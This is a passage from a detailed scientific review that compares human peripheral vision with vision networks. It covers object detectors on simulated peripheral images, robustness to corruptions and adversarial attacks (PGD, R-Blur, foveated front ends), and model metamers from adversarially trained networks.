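The improvement on TTM images is harder to interpret, because a network usually does better on a distortion after training on it. The COCO-Periph experiments have no matched control like Deza and Konkle's blur networks, so they can't separate the effect of training on texture-like distortion from the effect of training on degraded images in general. A detector trained on equally damaging blur and tested on TTM images would help to separate them.

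At the larger eccentricities, training raised AP much more for large objects than for small ones. The targets in the two-image task were small to medium, so the overall AP may overstate how much the training could help on that task.

Harrington and colleagues then tried to separate finding an object from naming it. They gave the part of Faster-RCNN that labels regions the enlarged box around the target, so the detector no longer had to find anything, and compared the probability it assigned to the target's category in the two images. On this task, the detector trained from scratch did worse than the standard one. The researchers suggest that peripheral training improved localisation more than identification, and note that this would suit one purpose of peripheral vision, choosing where to look next.

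That interpretation is plausible, but the labelling component normally receives a box that fits an object closely, and in this test the target might fill less than 3% of the box. Peripheral training may have changed how the component responds to badly fitting boxes without making it worse at naming objects. There is also no human result for comparison, since people were not asked to identify the target and learned its category before they answered.

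The AP results complicate the claim further, because AP counts a box as correct only if its label is also right. AP at 20° tripled after training, from 4.2 to 12.7, so the detector became better at finding and labelling objects together. This may be why MIT News reports that training improved both detection and recognition, although the test of naming alone showed the opposite. Better boxes could account for much of the gain in AP if the standard detector already labelled many displaced objects correctly. Scoring the labels separately for boxes that fit the displaced objects well would show whether naming improved.

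### Object size and clutter

People could detect larger targets further from fixation. This is unsurprising, since an object can be too small for the peripheral retina to resolve even in a sparse scene, as *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6* explains. People's critical eccentricity fell as clutter, measured by the number of labelled objects in the photograph, increased. The detectors' critical eccentricities stayed low regardless of target size and showed no clear relation to clutter, even for detectors trained on COCO-Periph.

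The clutter result is puzzling because the TTM images already contain the distortions that clutter causes. Observers who looked directly at these images also tended to find crowded scenes harder, so one would expect clutter to impair detectors given the same images. Harrington and colleagues conclude that detectors still lack human-like sensitivity to clutter, and *Object Detection in Deep Neural Networks Differs from Humans in the Periphery* suggests that changing the input may not be enough to produce that sensitivity.

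There are several reasons to doubt that clutter has no effect on the detectors, the most important being a floor effect. If a detector's accuracy drops to chance soon after 5° even when the target has no neighbours, clutter can hardly reduce it further. The detector's critical eccentricities will then all be low and similar, so they won't correlate strongly with anything, including clutter.

The 24-photograph test could easily have missed an effect of clutter, since it also missed the effect of object size. On the thousands of photographs in the validation set, the same detectors had much higher AP for large objects than for small ones. Part of that difference may come from displacement, because a small object needs to move less to lose its overlap with the true box. But detectors also do worse with small objects in untransformed photographs, so size clearly affects their performance.

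Even without a floor, chance would be a problem with only 24 photographs, because a correlation has to reach about 0.40 in either direction to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between clutter and a detector's critical eccentricity were −0.3, an experiment of this size would miss it about 70% of the time. Finding a significant correlation in people but not in a detector also wouldn't show that the two differ, because the difference between them might not be significant. For example, correlations of −0.5 for people and −0.1 for a detector would be compatible with the same underlying value.

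The measure of clutter is crude as well. Crowding comes mainly from objects close to the target, but the count includes labelled objects anywhere in the photograph and omits unlabelled ones. Twenty spectators on the far side of a stadium add 20 to the count without crowding a ball near the camera, while a lamp surrounded by unlabelled ornaments may count as the only object in its scene. Harrington and colleagues acknowledge both problems. An imprecise count weakens every correlation, so it could easily hide a weak effect on detectors. But it can't fully explain why detectors differed from people, because the same count did predict human performance.

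Object size may explain some of that relation in humans. Objects tend to appear smaller in photographs that contain many of them, and people find small targets harder to detect. Separating the effects of size and clutter would require comparing targets of the same size in sparse and crowded scenes, which is difficult with only 24 photographs.

The way the photographs were chosen could also hide an effect of clutter on detectors. The experiments used only targets that the standard Faster-RCNN had found with at least 50% confidence in the original photographs. This rule excludes any scene in which clutter made the detector fail even before the transform was applied. It gave detectors a fair chance, as intended, but it left a biased sample for studying why they fail.

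The experiments therefore provide good evidence that these detectors lose accuracy sooner in the simulated periphery than people do in the real one, but only weak evidence that the detectors are unaffected by clutter.

### Why indifference to clutter is not robustness

Even if detectors were truly indifferent to clutter here, they would not be robust to it, because they had little accuracy to keep. The following critical eccentricities are invented to show the difference:

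| Observer | Few objects | Many objects | Lost to clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 18° | 12° | 6° |
| A detector near the floor | 6° | 6° | 0° |
| A detector robust to clutter | 18° | 18° | 0° |

The second and third rows have the same loss, but only the detector in the third row would be useful in a crowded street. The person in the first row is more sensitive to clutter than the detector in the second, yet does better in both kinds of scene.

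Clutter does lower networks' accuracy on ordinary images, where they have more accuracy to lose, as it did for Volokitin and colleagues' small digit networks. It also affects far larger models that process images and text together. *Robust Grounding with MLLMs Against Occlusion and Small Objects* (2026) reports that recent models of this kind struggle in crowded scenes to find the object that a phrase describes. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that adding irrelevant objects to an image consistently lowered accuracy, most of all when their meaning conflicted with the target. These models and tasks differ from the COCO-Periph detectors, but the results make it less likely that vision networks are generally immune to clutter.

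Neither kind of zero in the table would help predict what a driver will miss. The weak correlations across photographs are a more serious obstacle than low average accuracy, because a researcher could rescale the output of a detector whose results were uniformly too low, but rescaling can't put the photographs in the right order.

Harrington suggested to MIT News that detectors may not use context as people do. Context can help a viewer interpret fragments. For example, a pale streak is more likely to be a fork if it is beside a plate. Context alone can't reveal which of two images contains the target, because the surroundings are the same in both. One way to test whether detectors use context less than people do would be to move the same target to an unlikely setting and check whether people lose more accuracy than detectors.

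### A better test of clutter, and later work

The image-editing method that removed the targets could also remove the objects around them. Researchers could do this for targets that a detector finds reliably at 10° and compare the detector's accuracy before and after. The target would stay the same size in the same place, so only clutter would change. For 24 photographs this would require 1,920 new syntheses, or roughly 4,000 to 6,000 hours on one core, a tiny fraction of the computing time used for the dataset.

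An even easier test needs no new images, because COCO-Periph already includes all 5,000 photographs in COCO's validation set at every eccentricity. For each labelled object, one could count the others within one pooling region's width and check whether detectors miss it more often as the count rises, comparing only objects of similar size. With thousands of objects, even a modest effect should be detectable.

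No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between people and detectors with newer detectors or a better measure of clutter. DuTell and colleagues, whose 2026 paper shares several authors with COCO-Periph, worked on the transform. They found that a fixed number of statistics describes a region less well as the region grows. A richer description would preserve more of an object far from fixation and might reduce the steep drop in detector results between 10° and 15°, but DuTell and colleagues did not run any detectors on their peripheral images.

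An undated model card, *VEDB SimCLR ResNet-18 β Periph-NF*, describes a comparison that the COCO-Periph experiments lack. Its network was trained on images with the centre masked and the periphery distorted by the foveated texture transform (NeuroFovea in the card) at a scaling factor of 0.4. A companion network was trained on the same masked images without the distortion. Any difference between the two should therefore come from the texture distortion, since both networks lost the centre of the image. SimCLR learns general image features without labels, so neither network can detect objects yet. Researchers could build a detector on each and run both on the two-image task.

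## Corruptions and adversarial noise: texture compared with blur

Images can also be degraded in ways unrelated to crowding. Fog lowers contrast, a cheap sensor adds grain, and an attacker may alter an image so that a network misclassifies it. Training on simulated peripheral images might make networks more robust to some of these changes. Any improvement could come from the texture-like distortion or from the general loss of detail, which blur can produce with far less computation.

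### Detectors on corrupted photographs

Harrington and colleagues tested their detectors on COCO-C, a set of COCO photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, called corruptions, at five levels of severity. The detectors received the damaged photographs without any peripheral transform, so a benefit could come only from what they had learned in training. All three are versions of Faster-RCNN, and the scores are average precision (AP):

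| Test images | Standard | Fine-tuned on all eccentricities | Trained on all eccentricities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged photographs | 36.7 | 36.1 | 33.8 |
| All corruptions | 17.34 | 17.47 | 16.72 |
| Mildest level | 25.08 | 24.80 | 23.28 |
| Most severe level | 9.57 | 9.84 | 9.88 |
| Changed brightness | 28.29 | 27.31 | 25.31 |
| Elastic distortion | 11.94 | 14.48 | 15.02 |

In the paper's table, the detector trained from scratch averages 16.72, below the standard detector's 17.34, although the paper's text says its average is slightly higher. Only the fine-tuned detector has a higher average than the standard one, by 0.13 points, and with a single training run of each detector, a difference that small could easily be chance.

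The detectors with peripheral training keep a slightly larger share of their undamaged score. The standard detector keeps 47%, the fine-tuned one 48% and the one trained from scratch 49%. At the most severe level, they keep 26%, 27% and 29%. But a detector can do better on this measure because it is worse on undamaged photographs. If it already misses small, faint objects there, a corruption that hides them doesn't lower its score.

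Elastic distortion, which pushes small patches of the image in different directions, accounts for much of the pattern. The detector trained from scratch keeps 44% of its score under this corruption, compared with 33% for the standard detector. Over the other 14 corruptions, the fine-tuned detector averages 17.68, just below the standard detector's 17.73. Harrington and colleagues also report a clear improvement for glass blur, which swaps nearby pixels to imitate the look of frosted glass. Scores fell slightly for noise and contrast changes.

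This is to be expected, because TTM lets features move while the training labels stay the same. A detector trained on such images has to recognise a bicycle even when parts of the wheel are slightly out of place, and elastic distortion poses much the same problem. By contrast, TTM is designed to preserve each region's contrast and amount of fine detail, so the training images contain few examples of added grain or faded contrast. Harrington and colleagues note that their transform resembles the geometric corruptions.

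The gain may therefore have little to do with peripheral vision. A detector trained on randomly warped photographs might improve as much on elastic distortion, but the experiment included no such control. Harrington and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on COCO photographs repainted in artistic styles made detectors more robust to corruption. Repainting also changes texture, but it does not simulate peripheral vision.

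### Attacks, and why they are hard to measure

A corruption is indifferent to the network, whereas an adversarial attack looks for the small change that harms a particular network most. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the network's error *L* changes with every pixel value, nudges each value in the harmful direction, and repeats:

$$x_i=\mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\!\left(x_{i-1}+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

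Here λ is the step size, and the clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of the original image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.004 is about the smallest change in brightness that an ordinary image file can store, which is too small to notice.

Such small changes work because their effects add up. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 values. Suppose a network computed its score by multiplying each value by a weight of plus or minus 0.01 and adding the results. An attacker who changed every value by 0.004 in the harmful direction would shift the score by 6. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.016. A network can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail completely under attack.

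PGD can also make a defence look better than it is. It relies on the gradient, which gives the direction to nudge each pixel. If a defence makes the gradient zero, erratic or misleading, PGD fails even though another method could find harmful changes. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation.

Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, describe several ways to detect gradient obfuscation. An attack with no limit on its size should bring accuracy to zero, since it can turn any image into any other. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as much harm as one that takes a single large step. An attacker who has the exact gradient should do better than one who approximates it. If a defence fails any of these checks, its measured robustness is suspect.

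If the foveated texture transform draws new noise each time, the gradient an attacker computes on one draw is partly wrong for the next. A fair test of adversarial robustness either fixes the noise or averages the gradient over many draws.

### The texture transform under attack

Deza and Konkle left open how texture-based foveation affects adversarial robustness. Gant, Banburski and Deza (2021) studied this question in a workshop paper, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of a Foveated Texture Transform Module*. They built the transform into VGG-11, a smaller version of VGG-19, so that it distorted the network's internal responses, or latent space, during training. They trained ten networks from different random starting points on 20 scene categories from Places, and another ten on 20 object categories from EcoSet, a collection of object photographs. They attacked the networks with PGD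 at several stages of training.

The module significantly improved accuracy under attack for scenes, especially at the point of lowest validation error, where training would normally stop. For objects, the improvement was not statistically significant. Scenes may gain more because texture helps to identify a forest or a beach, while identifying an object depends more on the arrangement of its parts, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

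Gant and colleagues found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which would be an advantage over many other defences. They also ran controls that distorted the latent space in directions unrelated to texture. These are the right controls because a network that has learned to tolerate any disturbance of its internal responses may resist attacks even if the disturbance doesn't resemble texture. However, the abstract omits the accuracies and the results of the controls, and it mentions no check for gradient masking. The study is evidence that the module can help with scenes, but it does not establish how much it helps or that texture is the reason.

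### Sampling the centre more densely

Vuyyuru and colleagues tested two front ends that don't use texture statistics. The first, "retinal fixations", resamples the photograph densely near a fixation point and sparsely further away, which magnifies the centre and squeezes the edges like a fisheye lens. The second, "cortical fixations", takes four square crops around the fixation point, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, resizes them all to 40 pixels, and sends each to its own branch of the network.

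Both average the network's scores over five fixation points. This could help even without any foveation, so one of the comparison networks, "coarse fixations", did the same with five ordinary crops. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the networks' accuracy without an attack was:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard ResNet | 59.46% |
| Coarse fixations | 61.28% |
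| Retinal fixations | 62.90% |
| Cortical fixations | 56.32% |

Retinal fixations did not reduce ordinary accuracy, while cortical fixations lowered it by about five points compared with coarse fixations. Under attack, both were usually more accurate than the better of the two comparison networks, by up to about 30 points for ε of 0.02 or less. The benefit disappeared for larger attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, the accuracy of both fell to about 0% at an ε of 0.05. After a preliminary look at the attacked images, Vuyyuru and colleagues speculate that the protection ends at about the point where people start to notice the change.

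They ran three checks to rule out gradient masking, and both front ends passed all three. Running the attack for up to 1,000 steps made little further difference.

To find out why retinal fixations helped, they shrank images uniformly and enlarged them again, which also discards detail. This made the network less robust. They concluded that uneven sampling had caused the improvement, and suggested that it pushes the network towards larger features. Another possibility is that the warping helps. The fixation point moved at random during training, so each object appeared stretched and squeezed in many ways, whereas uniform resizing kept its shape. Training a network on random warps with no fovea would distinguish between the two explanations.

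In the cortical fixation experiments, blurring the ordinary crops made a network slightly more robust. Using only the largest crop, shrunk to 40 pixels, helped more than blurring but less than using all four crops. Splitting the network into branches did not improve robustness by itself. So part of the benefit came from losing fine detail and part from combining scales.

### R-Blur

The most detailed results come from a front end based on blur. Shah, Kashaf and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that constant exposure to poor peripheral images is one reason why human vision is robust. Their transform, R-Blur, works as follows:

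1. Add random noise to the photograph, to imitate the variable responses of light receptors.
2. Make a colour copy and a grey copy.
3. Blur both copies more strongly with distance from the fixation point, each according to its own curve of visual acuity.
4. Mix them so that the result is colourful near fixation and greyer further out.

Like any blur, R-Blur cannot reproduce crowding, the feature of human peripheral vision that TTM was built to explain. Any robustness R-Blur provides is therefore evidence that a network can benefit from a simulated periphery without crowding.

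During training, the fixation point varies at random. At test, R-Blur processes the image at five fixation points, which another network chooses by predicting where people would look, and the scores are averaged. Shah and colleagues compared it with other defences on the same images, using the same basic ResNet and the same attack, a refined version of PGD with 25 steps. R-Warp is their name for Vuyyuru and colleagues' retinal resampling. VOneBlock is a front end that imitates filters and random variation in visual area V1. Adversarial training puts attacked images into the training set. These are their accuracies on ImageNet, with the attack column averaged over several sizes of attack:

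| Network | Undamaged | Common corruptions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified ResNet | 70.3% | 33.6% | 0.1% |
| R-Warp | 67.7% | 32.5% | 2.2% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 39.0% | 17.2% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 34.2% | 43.5% |

R-Blur does best on corruptions, keeping 64% of its accuracy on undamaged images, while the unmodified network keeps 48%. Its advantage grows with severity. At the mildest level it is about equal to the unmodified network (52% against 53%), and at the most severe it gets 23% right against 13%. Results on the full EcoSet collection followed the same pattern. Adversarial training is far better against attacks, as expected, since it trains on them. *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (Harrington and Deza, 2022) examines whether such training also makes a network represent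 images as the periphery does.

The corruption test somewhat favours R-Blur. Shah and colleagues left out Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur because R-Blur applies both, but seven of the remaining 17 corruptions were other kinds of noise or blur. They argue that training on one kind of noise does not usually protect a network against others, and that R-Blur also had the highest median accuracy in most categories of severe corruption. The similarity between R-Blur and some of the test corruptions is therefore unlikely to explain its whole advantage, though it could still inflate its average accuracy.

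The drop in ordinary accuracy is also large, at nearly ten points on ImageNet. Shah and colleagues argue that better fixation points could recover most of it. When they tried 49 fixation points per image and counted the image as correct if any of them gave the right answer, R-Blur came within two points of the unmodified network or did better. But the unmodified network had only one chance per image, and it would also score higher if it were given 49 crops and scored the same way.

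### Was R-Blur's robustness real?

Shah and colleagues took several precautions against gradient masking. They used the same sample of R-Blur's noise for every test image, so the attacker faced a fixed model. Increasing the attack from 25 steps to 50 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Averaging the gradient over ten samples made no difference, and a combination of four attacks, including some that do not use gradients, lowered accuracy by at most three points.

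The fixation points came from the unattacked images and stayed fixed, but a real attacker might also try to shift them to unhelpful places. This probably matters little, since five preset fixation points worked as well as the predicted ones, and an attacker could not move them.

R-Blur was also tested with a method that needs no gradients. The method adds random noise to an image 100,000 times, records how the network classifies each version, and calculates a distance within which, with at least 99.9% confidence, no change to the image could alter the majority answer. R-Blur achieved high accuracy by this standard on 200 images from each collection. A version trained without noise still achieved more than half that accuracy, which shows that the blur and loss of colour contribute to the robustness. The guarantee covers a classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies, not R-Blur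 as it is normally run, but it is still hard to dismiss R-Blur's robustness as a failure of the attack.

### Noise does more than blur

R-Blur combines several changes, and Shah and colleagues measured what happened when they removed or replaced each one. They used ten categories from EcoSet and an attack with an ε of 0.008:

| Version | Undamaged | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Complete R-Blur | 89% | 44% |
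| One central fixation | 88% | 34% |
| No blur | 87% | 17% |
| No noise | 90% | 11% |
| Only noise | 91% | 30% |
| Only blur, equal everywhere | 88% | 5% |
| Noise and blur, equal everywhere | 85% | 36% |

The unmodified network scored 0% under this attack. Noise alone therefore provides about two thirds of R-Blur's robustness here, and uniform blur alone provides very little.

Blur by itself is weak protection against adversarial attacks. It averages neighbouring pixels, so it removes nearly all of an attack that brightens and darkens them in a checkerboard pattern. But if the attacker brightens a whole patch by the same amount, the middle of the patch stays brightened after blurring. An attacker who knows about the blur will choose broad patterns of this kind, which are usually enough to fool the network. Training with noise, by contrast, penalises a network whose answer changes when many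 pixels change slightly.

The table also casts doubt on how much foveation itself contributes to R-Blur's robustness. With a single central fixation, R-Blur is no more robust than noise with uniform blur (34% against 36%, which is within the uncertainty for about 1,000 test images). The complete version does better mainly because it combines several fixations. Averaging several views alone is not enough, since an unmodified network that averaged five rotated, shifted or sheared versions of each image reached only 2.0% under attack on ImageNet. Several partly blurred views seem to help because each one disrupts a different part of the attacker's pattern, but Shah and colleagues did not test this directly.

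On ImageNet, noise alone gave 34% accuracy under the smallest attack, close to R-Blur's 35%. At ε = 0.004, noise alone fell to 10% and R-Blur to 18%, so R-Blur's other components matter more when the task is harder or the attack stronger. Uniform blur reached only 1% at this ε.

Given these results, much of R-Blur's lead over R-Warp could come from noise, which R-Blur had and R-Warp did not. The images, network and attack were the same. R-Blur led by 27 points against the smallest attack on ImageNet and by 18 points at an ε of 0.004, but this lead is weak evidence that blur is a better model of the fovea, or a better defence, than resampling. Adding the same noise to R-Warp would show how much of the lead remains.

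### Comparing texture with blur

No published experiment appears to have compared texture and blur under the same attack with the same images and network. The results for the two come from different tests:

| Study | Test | Front ends compared under the same conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | COCO-C corruptions, object detection | None; peripheral and standard training only |
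| Gant and colleagues | PGD, 20 categories of scenes or objects | Texture module and other latent distortions |
| Vuyyuru and colleagues | PGD, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Resampling, multiple crops and some blur |
| Shah and colleagues | Refined PGD and common corruptions, EcoSet and ImageNet | Blur, resampling and V1-like filters |

Gant and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both used EcoSet photographs, but with different categories, networks and versions of the attack. Shah and colleagues left the texture module out of their comparison because it acts on a network's internal responses, whereas R-Blur acts on pixels. Pramod and colleagues' experiment with human-like blur doesn't allow a comparison of texture and blur under attack either, because it included no attacks.

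Newer work on foveation often has aims other than robustness. Blauch (2026) presents FOVI, a foveated front end for vision networks, as a way to reduce the computation needed to process high-resolution images over a wide field of view, which matters for robots and self-driving cars. Sampling the edges of the image sparsely to save computation may or may not make a network harder to fool, and Vuyyuru and colleagues' results suggest that this would depend on the details of the sampling.

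The foveated texture transform also uses noise, which makes a direct comparison with blur more pressing. If R-Blur's robustness comes from its noise, the robustness of Gant and colleagues' scene classifiers may too, and the texture statistics may have added nothing. An experiment could train the same network architecture on undistorted, blurred and textured images, each with and without the same added noise, using the matched blur that Deza and Konkle made for scenes. A further control would mix the photograph's code with noise that had not taken on the local texture.

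Such an experiment is practical with the foveated texture transform. A 25-step attack on 1,000 images requires 25,000 passes through the transform, which would take about seven hours at one second each, or about 70 hours if the attacker averages ten gradients per step. TTM would need a new synthesis of two hours or more at every step. R-Blur takes less compute than either, since it slowed training only from 410 images per second to 369.

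The detectors trained on COCO-Periph allow a simpler test because they can take ordinary photographs as input. Harrington and colleagues did not test adversarial robustness, but a researcher could attack these detectors and the standard Faster-RCNN on the same untransformed images. The transform's randomness could not then mask the gradient, and any difference in robustness would come from training. Running the same attack on a detector trained with matched blur would show whether texture had contributed anything beyond the effect of blur.

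## Images synthesised from networks and shown to the human periphery

In Shah and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training protected a network against attacks far better than any simulated periphery did. The method makes no reference to human vision, but images reconstructed from an adversarially trained network's responses look rather like the output of a texture model, with the object's rough layout intact and its details scrambled. Anne Harrington and Arturo Deza noticed this resemblance and asked, in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, whether such networks are robust because they represent objects as human peripheral vision does.

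In one experiment, researchers synthesised images from networks and tested how well people could tell them from the originals at different distances from fixation, whereas the usual approach is to feed peripheral images to networks.

### Matching a network's response

The method follows the logic of the metamer tests of pooling models, with a trained network in place of the pooled statistics. Let *x* be a photograph and *g* the responses of one layer of the network. The program starts from random noise and looks for the image

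$$x'=\arg\min_{x_0}\lVert g(x)-g(x_0)\rVert_2$$

by adjusting the pixels of the candidate *x*₀ while the network itself stays fixed. If the difference reaches zero, *x* and *x′* are metamers of the network at that layer.

Harrington and Deza used the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. Each of this layer's 2,048 values is the average of one learned feature over the whole image. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so a great many images could produce the same responses. The last layer computes the label from these 2,048 values alone, so the network must give *x* and *x′* the same label.

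The study used two existing networks with this architecture. Other researchers had trained both on nine categories of animal, one in the standard way and the other adversarially. The "standard images" synthesised from the first network do not resemble the photographs, while the "robust images" from the second keep the animal's coarse structure.

For comparison, Harrington and Deza made texforms of the same photographs using a pooling model, so the texforms represent the kind of distortion that vision scientists already associate with the periphery. They made two versions of every image from different random noise. They excluded 18 of the 894 texform pairs from the analysis because the two versions were identical.

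### What twelve observers could distinguish

Twelve undergraduates took part, none of whom had heard of metamers or adversarial images. The pictures were 6.67° wide and appeared at eccentricities from 5° to 30°. In the oddity task, observers saw three pictures in the periphery, one after another for 100 milliseconds each, and picked the odd one out. Chance accuracy was 33.3%. In the matching task, they saw a picture at fixation and, a second later, one picture on each side, and chose the side that matched. Chance accuracy was 50%. The oddity task always came first, so nobody had looked directly at the pictures before seeing them in the periphery.

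In both tasks, some trials compared a synthesised image with its original and others compared two synthesised images. According to the paper's appendix, each observer did 72 oddity trials and 80 matching trials for each combination of image type, comparison and eccentricity, for a total of 5,472 trials over about six hours.

Observers could tell standard images from the originals almost perfectly at every eccentricity. They were near chance at every eccentricity when comparing two standard images, which look like noise. Broderick and colleagues' observer was also near chance when comparing two syntheses from the brightness model.

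Observers could usually distinguish robust images and texforms from the originals close to fixation, but accuracy fell towards chance further into the periphery. The decline was nearly the same for both image types in both tasks, and individual observers showed the same trends. Harrington and Deza estimated that robust images become indistinguishable from the originals slightly above 30° of eccentricity. This is an extrapolation, because 30° was the largest eccentricity they tested.

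The apparatus included a chin rest, but the paper doesn't mention an eye tracker. Showing a picture for 100 milliseconds leaves no time for an eye movement, but during the half-second gaps in the oddity task, observers who expected the next picture in the same place could have glanced towards it. Such glances would have raised peripheral accuracy for every kind of image, so they are a bigger problem for the 30° figure than for the comparison between robust images and texforms.

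### Similar curves and different causes

Harrington and Deza argue that if texforms capture some aspect of peripheral processing, and robust images become harder to distinguish at the same rate as texforms, then the adversarially trained network captures that aspect too.

Part of the similarity was built in, because Harrington and Deza chose the texforms' settings to make them as distorted as the robust images. These settings were the scaling factor and the position of the simulated fixation point. They measured the distortion with DISTS, the similarity score that tolerates rearranged texture. On 45 photographs, they looked for the settings that brought the texforms' average DISTS score closest to that of the robust images, and chose a scaling factor of 0.5. They then used the same texforms at every eccentricity.

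Matching the images in this way avoided two problems. If the texforms had been much more distorted than the robust images, the curves would have differed for that reason alone. If the distortion had grown with eccentricity, as in a proper peripheral model, the texforms might have been equally hard to distinguish everywhere, leaving a flat line with nothing to compare. After the matching, one would expect the curves to start at about the same height, but the experiment could still test whether they fell at the same rate.

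Most distortions become harder to see further from fixation, including some, such as blur, that have nothing to do with pooled texture. The pictures had about 38 pixels per degree, and the observers had normal eyesight, so near fixation they could make out details about 0.6 pixels wide. The finest visible detail is about four times as large at 10° as at fixation. If it keeps growing at that rate, it is about 1.6 pixels wide at 5° and 6.4 pixels wide at 30°. If someone blurred the photographs over a width of 8 pixels, as Deza and Konkle did for their uniformly blurred scenes, the images would therefore be easy to distinguish at 5° and very hard to distinguish at 30°. Observers' accuracy would fall towards chance, and by Harrington and Deza's reasoning the blurring program would then capture peripheral processing, even though blur can't explain crowding.

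The standard images don't rule out this explanation, because they differ so much from the photographs that people can distinguish them anywhere in the visual field. They show only that an extreme distortion stays visible. The missing control is a moderate distortion of another kind, such as blur or added noise, with the same average DISTS score as the robust images.

Such a control might not produce the same curve. DISTS penalises blur heavily, so a blur matched on that score would have to be fairly mild. By the rough calculation above, a blur 8 pixels wide would become invisible at around 38°, and one 4 pixels wide at around 18°. If matched blur became invisible much closer to fixation than the distortions in robust images and texforms did, the agreement between those two would be evidence that they share something, but if all three curves coincided, it would show only that the images were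 about equally distorted.

Harrington and Deza recognise that different distortions can be equally hard to see, so they also scored all the images with DISTS and mean squared error, both at full size and after shrinking them to imitate the periphery. Robust images and texforms had similar scores on both measures, though the robust images had slightly larger squared errors. They think this suggests that the network models the periphery better than texforms do, because it discards more without making the loss more visible.

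This is weak support. The texforms had been chosen to match the robust images on DISTS, so agreement on that score is expected. Squared error also rises with any change in pixel values, so a slight shift in overall brightness would increase it without making the network any more like peripheral vision.

In an informal test in the appendix, Harrington and Deza examined the resemblance more directly by using robust images as input to the texform program, and texforms as input to the network synthesis. If both methods discard the same information, applying one after the other should change little. The results looked alike, more so for a turtle than for a cat. But the test used only these two photographs, judged by eye, and Harrington and Deza say the comparison needs experiments with observers.

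One could also check whether the photographs whose robust versions are hard to distinguish have texforms that are hard to distinguish. Two unrelated distortions could produce the same average curve but would probably not be hardest to see in the same photographs. The existing data have too few trials per photograph for this check. The 12 observers did 5,184 oddity trials that compared robust images with originals, or about six per photograph, spread over six eccentricities.

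### Metamers that people cannot recognise

Earlier work on other networks suggests why standard images look like noise. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) synthesised images and sounds that matched a natural stimulus at one layer of a network, and called them model metamers. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested many more networks and asked people to name what a synthesised image showed, rather than judge whether it differed from the original.

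They chose the easier test because people can use anything in the visual system to notice a difference, including details that don't matter for recognition, while most of these networks learned only to label objects. A network could therefore ignore exactly what people ignore when they recognise a dog and still fail the stricter test of indistinguishability. But if people can't recognise the dog, the network must be ignoring something people need to recognise it. Such an image would also fail the stricter test, since people could tell it from a photograph of a dog.

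Feather and colleagues took 400 photographs in 16 categories and synthesised a metamer of each from several stages of every network. They kept a metamer only if the network's responses to it matched those to the original more closely than chance would explain, and the network gave both images the same label. Online participants viewed each image directly for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of the 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph.

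Metamers from early stages closely resembled the photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition declined at later stages and was near chance at the last ones. This happened with all ten standard networks in the first two experiments, including some that ranked among the best at predicting brain responses. It also happened with networks trained without labels and with networks trained on photographs with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape. A bias towards texture therefore doesn't explain why people can't recognise late-stage metamers.

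Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, though those from late stages were still harder to recognise than natural photographs. Feather and colleagues also trained networks on random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones. These did not produce the same benefit, so the improvement depends on the direction of the perturbation. Favouring smooth images during synthesis also made the standard network's metamers easier to recognise, but not by as much as adversarial training did.

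Other networks also usually failed to recognise metamers from a standard network's late stages. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network is insensitive to some differences between images for reasons specific to that network, and that adversarial training removes some of these insensitivities.

This offers a simpler account of Harrington and Deza's results. Standard training leaves the network with so many peculiarities that its metamers look like noise. Adversarial training removes enough of them that the metamers show a recognisable but distorted animal. As blur shows, a distorted animal may be harder to tell from the original in the periphery even if the distortion is not specific to peripheral vision.

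The two tests can also give different results. People usually can't name the object in a texform when they look straight at it, so a model that produced texforms would do badly on Feather and colleagues' test, although its statistics may describe the periphery quite well. Similarly, Feather and colleagues point out that speech synthesised from time-averaged sound statistics is unintelligible, even though there is good evidence that people use such statistics in hearing. Failing the test shows that a representation is not enough for recognition, but the brain may still use it for something else. Passing also proves little, as in the tests of pooling models.

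Nobody can yet apply the synthesis method to a brain, because it requires access to all the internal responses. *MAME* (2026) describes an adaptive search for metamers that relies on feedback from human observers. In principle, such a search could find distortions that people miss in the periphery, without assuming that a particular network or set of statistics is right.

### The networks' own answers

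Harrington and Deza also gave their images to the two networks. These are the percentages that each network labelled correctly, for pictures from two of the nine categories:

| Network | Originals | Standard images | Robust images | Texforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97% | 97% | 71% | 36.5% |
| Adversarial training | 85% | 0% | 85.5% | 59% |

Each network recognises the images synthesised from its own responses as well as it recognises the originals, which confirms that the synthesis worked. The standard network also recognises most of the images synthesised from the adversarially trained network, but the adversarially trained network recognises none of those synthesised from the standard one. This fits Feather and colleagues' finding that metamers from adversarially trained networks are more recognisable to other networks.

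The texform result is more interesting because neither network had trained on texforms. The adversarially trained network labels 59% of them correctly, compared with 36.5% for the standard one, even though it is worse on ordinary photographs. It keeps about 69% of its accuracy on photographs when tested on texforms, while the standard network keeps about 38%. Harrington and Deza infer that the adversarially trained network's representation is closer to models of peripheral processing.

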